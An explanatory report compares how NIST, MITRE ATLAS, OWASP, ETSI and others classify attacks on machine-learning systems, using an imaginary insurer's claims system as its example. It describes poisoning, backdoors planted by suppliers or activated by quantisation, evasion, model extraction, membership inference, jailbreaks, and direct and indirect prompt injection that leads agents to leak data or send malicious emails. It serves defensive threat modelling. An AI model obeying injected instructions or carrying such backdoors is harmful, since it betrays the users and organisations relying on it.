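# Taxonomies of threats to machine-learning systems and how they map onto OWASP, NIST and MITRE ATLAS categories

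## How machine-learning systems are built and attacked

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than hand-written rules. Its makers run a training program that adjusts a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software lacks, such as adding bad examples to the data. A threat taxonomy sorts attacks into named categories by a stated principle, so that people who build, test and defend AI systems can use the same name for the same attack.

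Three organisations publish the best-known schemes for classifying threats to machine-learning systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes voluntary standards and guidance, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes ranked lists of software risks and, in its AI Exchange, a much longer catalogue of AI threats and the controls against them.

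### One system from data to deployment

An imaginary travel insurer uses two machine-learning models to handle claims. Customers email a description of what went wrong and a photograph of a receipt. An image classifier labels the receipt as genuine or fake. A language model reads the email, looks up the policy, and either pays a small claim or refers the case to a person.

To build the classifier, the insurer gathers old receipts, a contractor labels each one genuine or forged, and the model learns from the labelled examples. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen assets in a typical production system, based on the platforms of Uber and Google. Besides the trained model file, these include the store of raw data, the programs that extract and check it, the labelling process, the repository of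 past models and the monitoring of live performance. According to the paper, a researcher typically works by hand on one machine with a fixed dataset, while a production system retrains itself often because live data drift away from the old examples. Retraining matters for security because anyone who sends data to the running system may be supplying part of its next training set.

The insurer downloads a language model that another company has already trained on text from the web, together with the software libraries that run it. It then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case a few thousand past replies to customers. The insurer then packages the new weights with application code, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's text) and credentials for logging in to other services. OWASP's *3. Development-time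 threats* counts system prompts among the assets that shape behaviour, and advises developers to keep credentials in a secret manager and out of any configuration that an agent can read.

Once the insurer deploys the system, each email becomes a query. The model was not trained on the current policy documents, so the system retrieves them. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* divides retrieval into five stages: collecting the documents, splitting them into passages and indexing them, fetching the passages that best match a query, inserting those passages into the prompt, and generating the answer. The customer sees only the question and the reply, not the retrieved passages. The index often fails to enforce the original documents' access rights, so a reply can contain text that the customer had no right to see.

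The last part of the system is its tools. The model produces a structured request, such as one to pay €80 on a given claim, and the surrounding program carries it out with the insurer's credentials. An AI system that uses tools to act, as this one does, is called an agent.

| Step | Assets | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Claims, receipts, labels | The insurer and its labelling contractor; customers supply the raw material |
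| Downloading a model | Weights, software libraries | The model's developer, the download site, the libraries' maintainers |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, training code, new weights | The insurer, and a cloud provider if it rents the machines |
| Packaging | Application code, system prompt, credentials | The insurer's engineers |
| Deployment | Running model, servers, logs | The insurer or a hosting company |
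| Queries | Emails, photographs, replies | Anyone who can send an email writes the input; the insurer stores it |
| Retrieval | Documents, search index | Everyone who can edit a document, and whoever runs the index |
| Tool calls | Payment and email permissions | The insurer grants them; suppliers may run the tools |

If the insurer had rented a hosted model, the weights and servers would belong to the supplier, but the insurer would still be responsible for its prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. OWASP recommends recording who is responsible for each component, since one product can mix hosted, downloaded and fine-tuned models.

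### The basic attacks

*Data poisoning* means corrupting training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes a case from VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, and the system began to misclassify that family. The attacker did not need to break in, because the service learned from files that strangers uploaded.

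In *model poisoning*, an attacker tampers directly with a model's parameters or code rather than its training data. Help Net Security's *MITRE partners with Microsoft to address generative AI security risks* (2023) describes a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered a pre-trained language model to return false facts and then uploaded it to the largest public model hub. Anyone who downloaded it risked spreading the misinformation.

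A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. BadNets (2017), the first published example of planting one through poisoned data, targeted image classifiers. The researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, so it mislabelled any later image with the patch. A test on ordinary images would not reveal the problem, because none of them has the patch. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning either the data or the weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived fine-tuning, so the insurer could inherit one from a pre-trained model even after fine-tuning it.

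*Evasion* alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. In one common version, given an input *x* and a classifier *f*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*, where *t* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes push the output towards *t*. An attacker without them can query the model instead, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on real signs. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, one team found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on cropping, masking or blurring images and used no optimisation.

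*Model extraction* means copying a model, or learning its details, by querying it. For example, a logistic regression with *d* input features returns the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), so ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Each query gives one linear equation in the *d* + 1 unknowns that make up *w* and *b*, and *d* + 1 independent queries recover the whole model if the service returns exact probabilities. Queries reveal much less about large neural networks, but researchers have used queries alone to recover the width of the internal layers of commercial language models and, up to symmetries, one full layer of weights.

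*Membership inference* means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so a widely used test measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if the error is below the average for the training data. If the training set consists of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a person's diagnosis.

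*Prompt injection* is input text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. For example, an attacker could use prompts to MathGPT, an application that answered mathematics questions using the language model GPT-3, to reach the host system's settings and the secret key for the application's GPT-3 account. In the indirect form, the instructions are in material that the model reads, and the user is often the victim. Help Net Security describes a ChatGPT case in which a malicious website, read through a plugin, could take over a chat session and steal the conversation's history. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes an attack that spreads by email, in which a message instructs the model reading it to send malicious emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

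Both forms of prompt injection work because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem with queries that keep the command separate from the data. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that prompt injection probably has no complete fix, because it exploits what makes language models useful.

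*Resource exhaustion* means making a system use so much computing time or money that it slows down or stops for everyone else. An attacker can do this by placing a short instruction on a web page for the model to carry out a long, looping task before it answers.

An intruder could also ignore the model and break into the insurer's customer database. NIST's taxonomy leaves such attacks to general cybersecurity. OWASP's category *4. Runtime conventional security threats* includes ordinary break-ins only where the result is specific to AI, such as when someone changes what the model does by hacking a database of retrieved documents.

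### What attacks damage, and what defenders can change

Security engineers usually describe damage in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owners intended, and availability means that the system works when legitimate users need it. Model extraction and membership inference violate confidentiality, evasion and backdoors violate integrity, and resource exhaustion violates availability. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers already use that word for leaks of both model details and personal data.

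Poisoning and prompt injection fit less neatly. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" they had filled with words from legitimate mail, and it blocked so many good messages that it became nearly useless, which is an attack on availability. The VirusTotal attacker also corrupted training data, but did so to get one kind of file misclassified, which is an attack on integrity. An injected instruction can make the insurer's assistant leak a file, give a false answer or stall.

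A threat is a way a system could be harmed, whether or not it has happened. For example, a stranger might email the insurer a "claim" containing hidden instructions to pay out. A vulnerability, in the definition Bitton and colleagues use, is a characteristic that makes an asset prone to attack. The insurer's system has two, because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data and the payment tool accepts any amount. A mitigation (also "control" or "defence") makes the threat less likely or less harmful. If the insurer requires a person to approve payments above €100, the model's weakness remains, but the insurer loses less money through it. OWASP adds that a threat becomes a risk when it exploits a vulnerability, so the same email matters much less to a chatbot that cannot pay anyone.

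### What a taxonomy is for

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, ideally before release, how someone could attack a system. The Infosecurity Magazine article organises it around four questions: what system the team is building, how that system could fail or come under attack, which measures to take, and whether those measures were enough. The article uses ATLAS and OWASP's ranked lists only for the second question, and other frameworks for the rest. That seems about right, because the insurer's team can check each asset in the table above against the categories one at a time, but can't use a list of attacks to work out which assets it has.

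Teams can also use the same categories as a test plan. For example, a team that has spent a month on prompt injection can quickly see that it has never checked the model weights it downloaded.

Shared categories also let people count incidents. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used MITRE ATT&CK, ATLAS's older counterpart for attacks on ordinary computer networks, to classify 832 accounts it had banned for malicious activity. These accounts had used AI to carry out attacks rather than attacking AI systems, but the same method can be applied to attacks on AI. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the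 most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker was.

Reports of attacks on AI systems have no such settled vocabulary. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, and the slides for the event, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, list ATLAS among the existing resources. NIST is considering separate guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. (The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, in such documents; the meaning is the same.)

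Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* presents a grid that he designed with Sounil Yu. Its rows are eight classes of AI asset, and its columns are six defensive functions, from governing to recovering. A security manager checks what the organisation has in place for each of the 48 cells. An empty cell may mean a gap in defences or a job that nobody owns.

### Lists, catalogues and the choice of a sorting principle

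A strict taxonomy should have a place for every threat within its scope, so a missing threat probably falls outside that scope or was left out by mistake. A ranked list includes only the worst threats. OWASP says its top 10 for language models is deliberately incomplete and meant to raise awareness, so a threat may be missing because the editors thought ten others were more pressing. A knowledge base such as ATLAS contains entries backed by observed attacks or realistic demonstrations, and it grows as people report more. A threat may be missing from it because nobody has documented a case yet.

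The sorting principle matters in practice, as MITRE found with ATT&CK. Its Defense Evasion category had grown to more than 40 techniques and combined hiding from security tools with disabling them, though defenders need to respond differently to each. The ATT&CK team decided to split the category in version 19, due in April 2026, according to Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19*.

Schemes for classifying threats to AI systems differ fundamentally in which property they sort by. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a policy document, and the insurer's AI assistant then emails a customer's file to a stranger. The engineer who has to fix the problem wants to know at what stage the document got in. A privacy officer wants to know what the attacker was after and what access the attack required, while an incident responder needs the sequence of actions. A manager with a small budget wants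 to know how this threat compares with other risks and which control to pay for first. Each of these is a reasonable way to sort threats, and each groups together cases that another separates.

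## Sorting threats by supply chain, development and production

An attack can enter a machine-learning system at three stages. The *supply-chain stage* covers everything an organisation obtains from others: data, pre-trained models, software libraries and hosted services. The *development stage* covers the organisation's own data preparation, training, fine-tuning, testing and packaging. In the *production stage*, the deployed system takes inputs and produces outputs or actions. For the travel insurer, the downloaded language model belongs to the supply chain, the fine-tuning run to development, and a customer's email to production.

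### Why stages are useful

Each stage usually has a different owner. At the insurer, buyers choose the suppliers, data scientists run the training and an operations team watches the live system, so each group can find the threats it is responsible for in a list sorted by stage. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides security duties in a similar way. Most of its principles name the parties mainly responsible: "developers", who create or adapt a model; "system operators", who build it into their infrastructure; and "data custodians", who control the data's permissions and integrity. One organisation can have several of these roles. The insurer is both a developer and a system operator, because it adapts a model and runs it.

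Each stage also has its own entry points. A supply-chain attacker has to change something the insurer will download. Attacking development requires access to the insurer's staff or machines, while attacking production may require only an email account. A team can list these entry points without first guessing who the attacker is or what they want.

The best argument for the scheme is probably that some defences work only if applied at the right time. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires developers to document where they got public training data, and recommends recording at least the source (such as the web address) and the date. These details would be hard to reconstruct a year later, but with them a developer who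 learns that a page was poisoned during a certain week can check whether the training set contains that version.

Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, also argue, more generally, that a defence that works in one phase may be irrelevant or too weak in another. Checking the training data, for example, does not protect against a malicious email that arrives after release. They rely on examples like this and report no trial showing that teams find more threats when they sort them by stage.

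Sorting threats by stage may also correct for the research's bias toward attacks on data and models. In *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, Chen and Babar (2022) collected 52 papers on threats to machine-learning systems. Fifteen dealt with attacks on data, 30 with attacks on models and only seven with attacks on the surrounding system. A team that drew its list of threats only from this literature would learn little about threats to download sites and build servers.

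### Threats from suppliers

An *unsafe model file* runs harmful code on the computer that opens it. Many developers save models in Pickle, a Python format that can contain code as well as numbers, and loading the file runs the code. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the public hub Hugging Face in early 2024. Others were still finding such files there a year later.

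Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a similar weakness. Its "Lambda layers" let developers put small Python functions inside a model, and an attacker could put malware there. Later versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks this, but to stay compatible with old models, they still load files in the old format unsafely. An attacker can therefore use that format to run malware even if an insurer's software is fully updated. Unsafe files belong to the supply-chain stage because the harm can happen as soon as someone loads the file, before the insurer has trained or tested anything.

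An attacker makes a *tampered model* by changing its weights, so it may still load normally and work well on most inputs. The insurer did not see the original training, so it has no unaltered version to compare the weights with. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies in seven other countries describes a hybrid in which an attacker hides pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus software may not scan. Loading or running the model can reassemble the pieces.

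*Compromised libraries* reach the insurer with the tools its engineers use. In late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python libraries. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, kept its own package of that name in a separate store for its nightly test builds. Python's installer searched both stores and gave priority to the public one, so people who installed the nightly build got the attacker's package, even though the attacker hadn't changed PyTorch's own code. According to Smith and Ingram, the package collected usernames, system files and the contents of home directories and sent them out.

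*Bad third-party data* can come from a careless vendor or from an attacker who altered a public dataset before anyone downloaded it. A buyer can compare the file's checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the publisher's. A match shows only that the copy is what the publisher released, so a dataset poisoned before release still passes. The eight agencies also include low-quality and biased data, although no attacker is involved. Such data belong to the supply chain because the insurer can test or refuse them before mixing them with its own.

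Renting machines or using hosted services exposes an organization to the supplier's weaknesses. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in which someone with physical access to a graphics processor recovers the entire model by reading the unencrypted traffic between the processor and the rest of the computer. If the insurer rents its processors, it has to trust the provider's staff and physical security.

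### Threats during development

During development, the attacker may be a member of staff. A bribed claims handler could mark forged receipts as genuine, and the classifier would learn to accept similar forgeries. *Poisoned internal data* and *insiders* belong to this stage because only the insurer can decide who may edit the labels and who checks them.

*Altered training code* can do similar damage while the stored data remain correct. Smith and Ingram give the example of preprocessing, which turns raw data into the numbers a model learns from. An attacker could skew the scaling of those numbers, add noise to images or cut texts short. Inspecting the insurer's receipts and labels would reveal nothing wrong, since the damage happens later. This is a development threat because the insurer's own engineers write, store and run the code, even if they use other people's libraries.

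*Stolen artefacts* include training data, weights and system prompts. Organisations often keep training data in one place for efficient retrieval, which also makes it easier to steal. ETSI requires developers to have separate environments for development and tuning, and to keep non-public training data only there. Theft can also help attackers prepare a later attack. For example, a forger who has the receipt classifier's weights can plan an evasion without querying the live system.

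### Threats to a running system

Most production threats need a model that answers the attacker's queries or reads the attacker's material. *Evasion* and *prompt injection* are production threats because they leave the model unchanged, so an inspection before release would find no sign of tampering. The damage from prompt injection also depends on which documents and tools the insurer has connected to the model. Smith and Ingram cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an assistant for office work, in which retrieved documents could cause the model to leak data.

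*Model extraction* requires queries, often many, and their pattern may be visible only in the live service's logs. *Membership inference* and *model inversion* also rely on the model's outputs. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs features of the training data. Researchers have used it to recover recognisable faces from a facial-recognition model. *Resource exhaustion* requires a live service, where it can disrupt users or increase the operator's bills.

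Smith and Ingram argue that for an attacker who has already broken into the insurer's servers, ordinary hacking is often more practical than calculating tiny changes to an input. The attacker could slow the receipt classifier down, or make it flag so many genuine receipts that staff stop trusting it. Traditional security reviews look for stolen data and extra privileges, so they may miss an intruder who only wants to make the model worse.

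### Where published schemes draw the lines

Published schemes agree fairly well on what belongs in production, but they put the supply chain in very different places. *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (Sotiropoulos, 2024), a book for security professionals, has one part on attacks during model development and another on attacks on deployed AI. Supply-chain attacks are in the development part, beside poisoning and tampering. Sotiropoulos first treats poisoning as something that happens inside an organisation, then warns that the same attack can come from a supplier. A separate part on generative AI includes a second chapter on poisoning, so the book sorts threats partly by stage and partly by technology.

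The book also contains a threat library for use in threat modelling. Sotiropoulos added ordinary cybersecurity threats to it and divided supply-chain attacks more finely than NIST did in its 2023 taxonomy. He left out many of NIST's other subcategories because he thought too much detail could overwhelm a team.

Smith and Ingram sort threats first by five components (learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware) and then by four phases (data preparation, model development, deployment, and operation and maintenance). They treat the supply chain as a way into several phases rather than a separate phase, because a project depends on outside data at the start and on outside libraries and services for as long as it runs. This is more realistic than a single supply-chain stage at the beginning, but it leaves the insurer's buyers without a list of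 their own.

Chang and colleagues at Cisco give the most detailed list of supply-chain threats, with 22 types in four groups.

| Group | Threat types |
|---|---|
| Artifact and format vulnerabilities | Code that runs when a file loads; backdoors specific to a file format; injection through templates or tokenizers (programs that split text into units for the model); hidden programs or libraries; abuse of archives or compression; altered metadata; inconsistent formats and poisoned arrays |
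| Model manipulation and tampering | Poisoned training data; poisoned weights or backdoors; malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights) or merged models; altered labels; altered snapshots or pieces of a model |
| Dependency and distribution compromise | Malicious packages or tools; compromised download sites; lookalike names; replaced or downgraded dependencies; compromised build systems and swapped files |
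| Operational and runtime threats | Code execution on load; unauthorised system access; unauthorised network access or data theft; model extraction; concealment or evasion at run time; tampering with monitoring or forensic records |

They count five operational threats but name six, so the total could equally be 23. More seriously, the operational group describes what an attack does, whereas the other groups mostly describe where a compromise is located. A malicious Pickle file therefore fits in two places, as code in a file and as code execution on load. Model extraction doesn't require a bad supplier, since a customer can do it with queries, and the insurer's own staff could alter labels. The list would make a good checklist for someone scanning model files, but "supply chain" is too narrow a name for it. Cisco's wider framework sorts threats by 19 attacker objectives, and Chang and colleagues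 link each supply-chain threat to these objectives.

The main government scheme, the UK's voluntary code of January 2025, has more stages: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. On publishing it, the government acknowledged that international frameworks had "no consistent view" of the AI lifecycle. ETSI kept the five phases and the code's 13 principles in its standard of December 2025, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported the following month that the UK code would soon change to match the standard. Securing the supply chain is the seventh principle and falls under development, as it does in the book. The code and the book are not entirely independent, since the government commissioned Sotiropoulos to write the code's implementation guide, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

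ETSI sorts duties rather than threats, which moves much of the work to earlier phases. Nine of its 13 principles belong to design or development. For example, limiting how fast customers can query a model defends against extraction in production, but ETSI lists it under development because developers must build it in.

The three-stage scheme also has gaps at the start and end of a system's life. Some risks begin with a design choice. For example, picking a model that accepts images for a job that needs only text gives attackers an extra type of input to exploit. Other risks remain after a system is retired. If the insurer replaces its receipt classifier but forgets to delete the old weights and training data, a thief can still steal them, even though nobody is developing or running that model any more.

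The eight-nation guidance defines the supply chain most broadly, dividing it into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. In March 2026 the agencies added sections on quarantining outside data and testing models' performance, as listed in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance also includes evasion and the exposure of training data. The agencies recognise that exposure is mainly a risk when the model is in use, but include it because organisations can reduce it before deployment.

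These disagreements arise because "supply chain" names a source, whereas "development" and "production" name periods, and supplies keep arriving after release. The insurer will install library updates for years, and the supplier of a hosted model can replace it at any time. The three-stage scheme therefore needs a rule, and the most practical one is to file under supply chain anything that an outsider made and the insurer chose to install, whenever it arrives. The buyers then remain responsible for updates as well as first purchases.

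### Threats that cross stages

Even with that rule, many threats involve more than one stage. Suppose the insurer's language model came with a backdoor that makes it approve any claim when an email contains a certain phrase. The backdoor arrives when the insurer downloads the model, but the insurer loses money months later. If it files the threat only under supply chain, the operations team may never watch for odd payments, and if it files the threat only under production, the buyers may never ask where the model came from. It helps to record separately where a threat enters, where it does harm and where a defence can work.

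| Threat | Enters in | Does harm in | A defence can work in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by a model's supplier | Supply chain | Production | Supply chain, development and production |
| Malicious library such as torchtriton | Supply chain | Development | Supply chain and development |
| Stolen weights that help a forger | Development | Production | Development and production |
| Evasion by an ordinary customer | Production | Production | Development and production |
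| Membership inference | Production | Production | Development and production |
| Poisoned feedback from users | Production | Production, after retraining | Production and development |

Developers can make a model harder to fool in production by training it on deliberately altered inputs, so the eight agencies could reasonably treat evasion, a production attack, as a matter for earlier stages. Supply-chain attacks can do their harm before a product exists, as torchtriton did by stealing from the people building the models.

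Compressing a model can also make a threat harder to assign to one stage. To run a model on cheaper hardware, engineers often *quantise* it, storing its weights less precisely, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite research on language models and object detectors in which the small changes from quantisation trigger hidden behaviour. A supplier could ship a full-precision model that passes the insurer's tests but contains a backdoor that the insurer's own engineers activate when they quantise the model. The flaw comes from the supplier, becomes active in development and does its harm in production. The insurer's tests can catch it only if they cover the compressed version that will actually run.

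A system that learns from its users has no clean boundary between development and production. If the insurer adds each month's receipts to the training set, a customer's photograph belongs to both stages, like the files in the VirusTotal case. Smith and Ingram add that an attacker can send in bad examples while the model is adapting to legitimate drift in the data.

ETSI deals with this by having developers repeat the early stages. They must check and clean data again whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. They should also treat a major update as a new version and run new security tests. The insurer could then assign each threat a stage for a particular version, so that the same email is a production input for March's model and training data for April's. This works well for monthly retraining but less well for a system that changes a little every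 hour, because no single update may be large enough to count as major. The data checks would still apply.

Agents cause a similar problem with tools. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's real database tool, but with a higher priority. Agents that ask for the database then connect to the attacker's version. An outsider supplied the tool, but the agent selected it while running, without a buyer choosing it or an engineer installing it. A check at purchase would come too early, so the insurer would have to control which tools its agent can find, and verify a tool's identity each time the agent connects to it.

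The three columns are easier to fill in for a plan than for a real incident. When the insurer notices a strange payment, it knows that the harm occurred in production, but the cause could be that morning's email, a bad fine-tuning example or a model it downloaded last year. Investigators would have to work backwards from what the system did, and they might never find the stage at which the threat entered.

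## How NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's aims and abilities

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is built around what the attacker wants and how much access the attack requires. Neither can be inferred from the stage at which an attack enters a system. The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary cyberattacks and accidental failures to other standards.

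### The case for a common language

Machine-learning researchers and security engineers use different terms, and researchers had already proposed several competing classifications of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues set out to unify them. They also had many papers to organise, since researchers posted more than 11,000 on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

A stronger reason for a common language is that results in this field are hard to compare. Cryptographers can prove some systems secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers have to judge a defence by the attacks it has survived. Researchers have often tested their defences only against weak attackers, and one team broke 13 published defences against evasion by designing attacks specifically for them. If a vendor tells the travel insurer that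 a product stops evasion, the insurer should ask what the testers assumed an attacker could see and do, and NIST's categories provide standard terms for the answer.

NIST published a first draft of its taxonomy, NISTIR 8269, in October 2019 (NIST, 2019) and replaced it in March 2023 with the draft of a new document, AI 100-2. The finished version, AI 100-2e2023, came out in January 2024, despite the year in its label. According to Cisco, which employed two of the co-authors, that edition sorted attacks by three objectives and added a fourth, misuse, for generative AI. In March 2025 NIST published the current edition, AI 100-2e2025, which it says has a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks and mitigations.

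The index gives each type of attack a number. In his slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, lead author Vassilev (2025) argues that the numbers let other documents refer to a specific attack, and that companies could build products that check compliance against them. He also hopes universities will use the index to plan courses. The slides date from a few weeks after publication, so they contain no evidence that any of this has happened. They describe the taxonomy as "maintained annually", but the gaps between editions have been longer than a year.

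### System type and learning stage

*Predictive AI* assigns a label or a number to an input, as the insurer's receipt classifier does. *Generative AI* produces new content, such as the replies the insurer's language model writes. Vassilev and colleagues give each type its own list of attacks, though the lists overlap considerably. They note that a generative model can do a predictive job, such as judging whether a review is positive. If the insurer asked its language model to label receipts as genuine or fake, the security team would have to check both lists.

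NIST recognises two stages of learning, training and deployment. During training, an attacker who controls some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code can carry out some form of poisoning. Evasion and most privacy attacks happen after deployment. For generative AI, the training stage includes the original training on a huge dataset and later fine-tuning, often by a different company.

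The stage refers to when the attacker acts, so it corresponds to where a threat enters a system, not to where it does harm.

### What the attacker wants

Three of NIST's objectives for attackers are *availability breakdown*, *integrity violation* and *privacy compromise*. These correspond to the standard security properties, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. In a generative system, privacy also covers the documents the model can read, so a customer who gets the claims assistant to reveal someone else's claim compromises privacy.

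*Misuse enablement* applies only to generative AI. The attacker gets around the owner's technical restrictions on what the system may produce, often with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written for that purpose. For example, a customer might get the insurer's assistant to write a convincing phishing email. The assistant still works for everyone else and leaks nothing, and the victims may be people who have never dealt with the insurer. This could count as an integrity violation, since the assistant is doing something its owner tried to prevent, but Vassilev and colleagues treat it separately. They don't divide it by kind of harm, because the same tricks often work against many restrictions.

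The taxonomy's fifth branch, *supply-chain attacks*, is not an aim, since a supplier who plants a backdoor in a model still wants to damage its integrity or steal information. The branch covers only attacks that exploit how models learn, so it leaves out malicious libraries such as torchtriton. The index lists only model poisoning in this branch, but the text also discusses poisoned data. For instance, some publishers distribute a training dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their contents.

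### What the attacker can do

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI. The examples from the insurer show how ordinary some of them are.

| Capability | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data control | Adding or changing some training examples | A customer sends receipts that the insurer later trains on |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | A supplier alters the weights of a pre-trained model |
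| Testing-data control | Changing the inputs that the finished model receives | A forger retouches a photograph of a receipt |
| Label limit | Having no say over the labels of poisoned examples | A customer sends receipts, but a contractor labels them |
| Source-code control | Changing the training code or a library it uses | An employee of a cloud provider edits the training program |
| Query access | Sending inputs and seeing the model's answers | A customer submits claims and sees which ones pass |

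Under the label limit, the attacker does not control the labels on the training data, which makes poisoning harder. This happens, for example, when attackers submit malware to a service that labels files with antivirus software. Poisoning under this limit is called *clean-label poisoning*.

Query access also varies in how much it reveals. If a model returns a confidence score, an attacker can see whether each small change to an input helps and use this to estimate which change to try next. If it returns only "genuine" or "fake", the attacker can still search for the boundary between the two answers, but learns less from each query.

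NIST lists four attacker capabilities for generative AI. Training-data control, model control and query access are also on its list for predictive AI, while *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while running, is new. NIST separates the two forms of prompt injection because an attacker needs query access to inject a prompt directly and resource control to do it indirectly. Model control is easier to get than it sounds, since anyone can change a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune their hosted models. Attackers have used fine-tuning to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

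Attackers' capabilities are probably the most useful part of the scheme for a system's designer, who can often remove them without knowing anyone's motives. If the insurer stopped training on customers' photographs, its customers would lose training-data control and could no longer poison the classifier that way.

### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's design and any defences. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and may only be able to query it. A *grey-box* attacker is in between, and might know the model's design but not its weights, or know both but not the training data.

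An attacker's knowledge of a model is different from their control over it. A former employee with a copy of the receipt classifier's weights can study them but can't change the version that the insurer runs.

Black-box attacks can be very simple. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-recognition checks. People wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of someone else to try to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They controlled the input and needed no knowledge of the model. In NIST's terms, these were evasion attacks, like attacks that make tiny, calculated changes to an image.

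An attacker's knowledge can also grow during an attack, so "black-box" describes only what they know at the start. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email filter by training an imitation of it, studying the imitation and using what they learned against the real filter. Attacks developed on one model often work on another, so public weights can help an attacker who can only query a private model. Model extraction also helps, because each detail it reveals brings the attacker closer to white-box knowledge.

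### The numbered index

The March 2025 edition has 23 numbered attacks in five branches. Each full code begins with "NISTAML", so evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022.

| Branch | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning (.011); clean-label poisoning (.012); data poisoning (.013); energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013); indirect prompt injection (.015); prompt injection (.018) |
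| Integrity violations (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012); clean-label backdoor (.021); evasion (.022); backdoor poisoning (.023); targeted poisoning (.024); black-box evasion (.025); model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013); indirect prompt injection (.015); prompt injection (.018); backdoor poisoning (.023); targeted poisoning (.024); misaligned outputs (.027) |
| Privacy compromises (.03) | Model extraction (.031); reconstruction (.032); membership inference (.033); property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015); prompt injection (.018); backdoor poisoning (.023); membership inference (.033); prompt extraction (.035); leaking information from user interactions (.036); training data attacks (.037); data extraction (.038); compromising connected resources (.039) |
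| Misuse violations (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply-chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

*Energy-latency* attacks are availability attacks that use inputs to make the model consume unusual amounts of energy or time. They are a form of resource exhaustion and require only query access.

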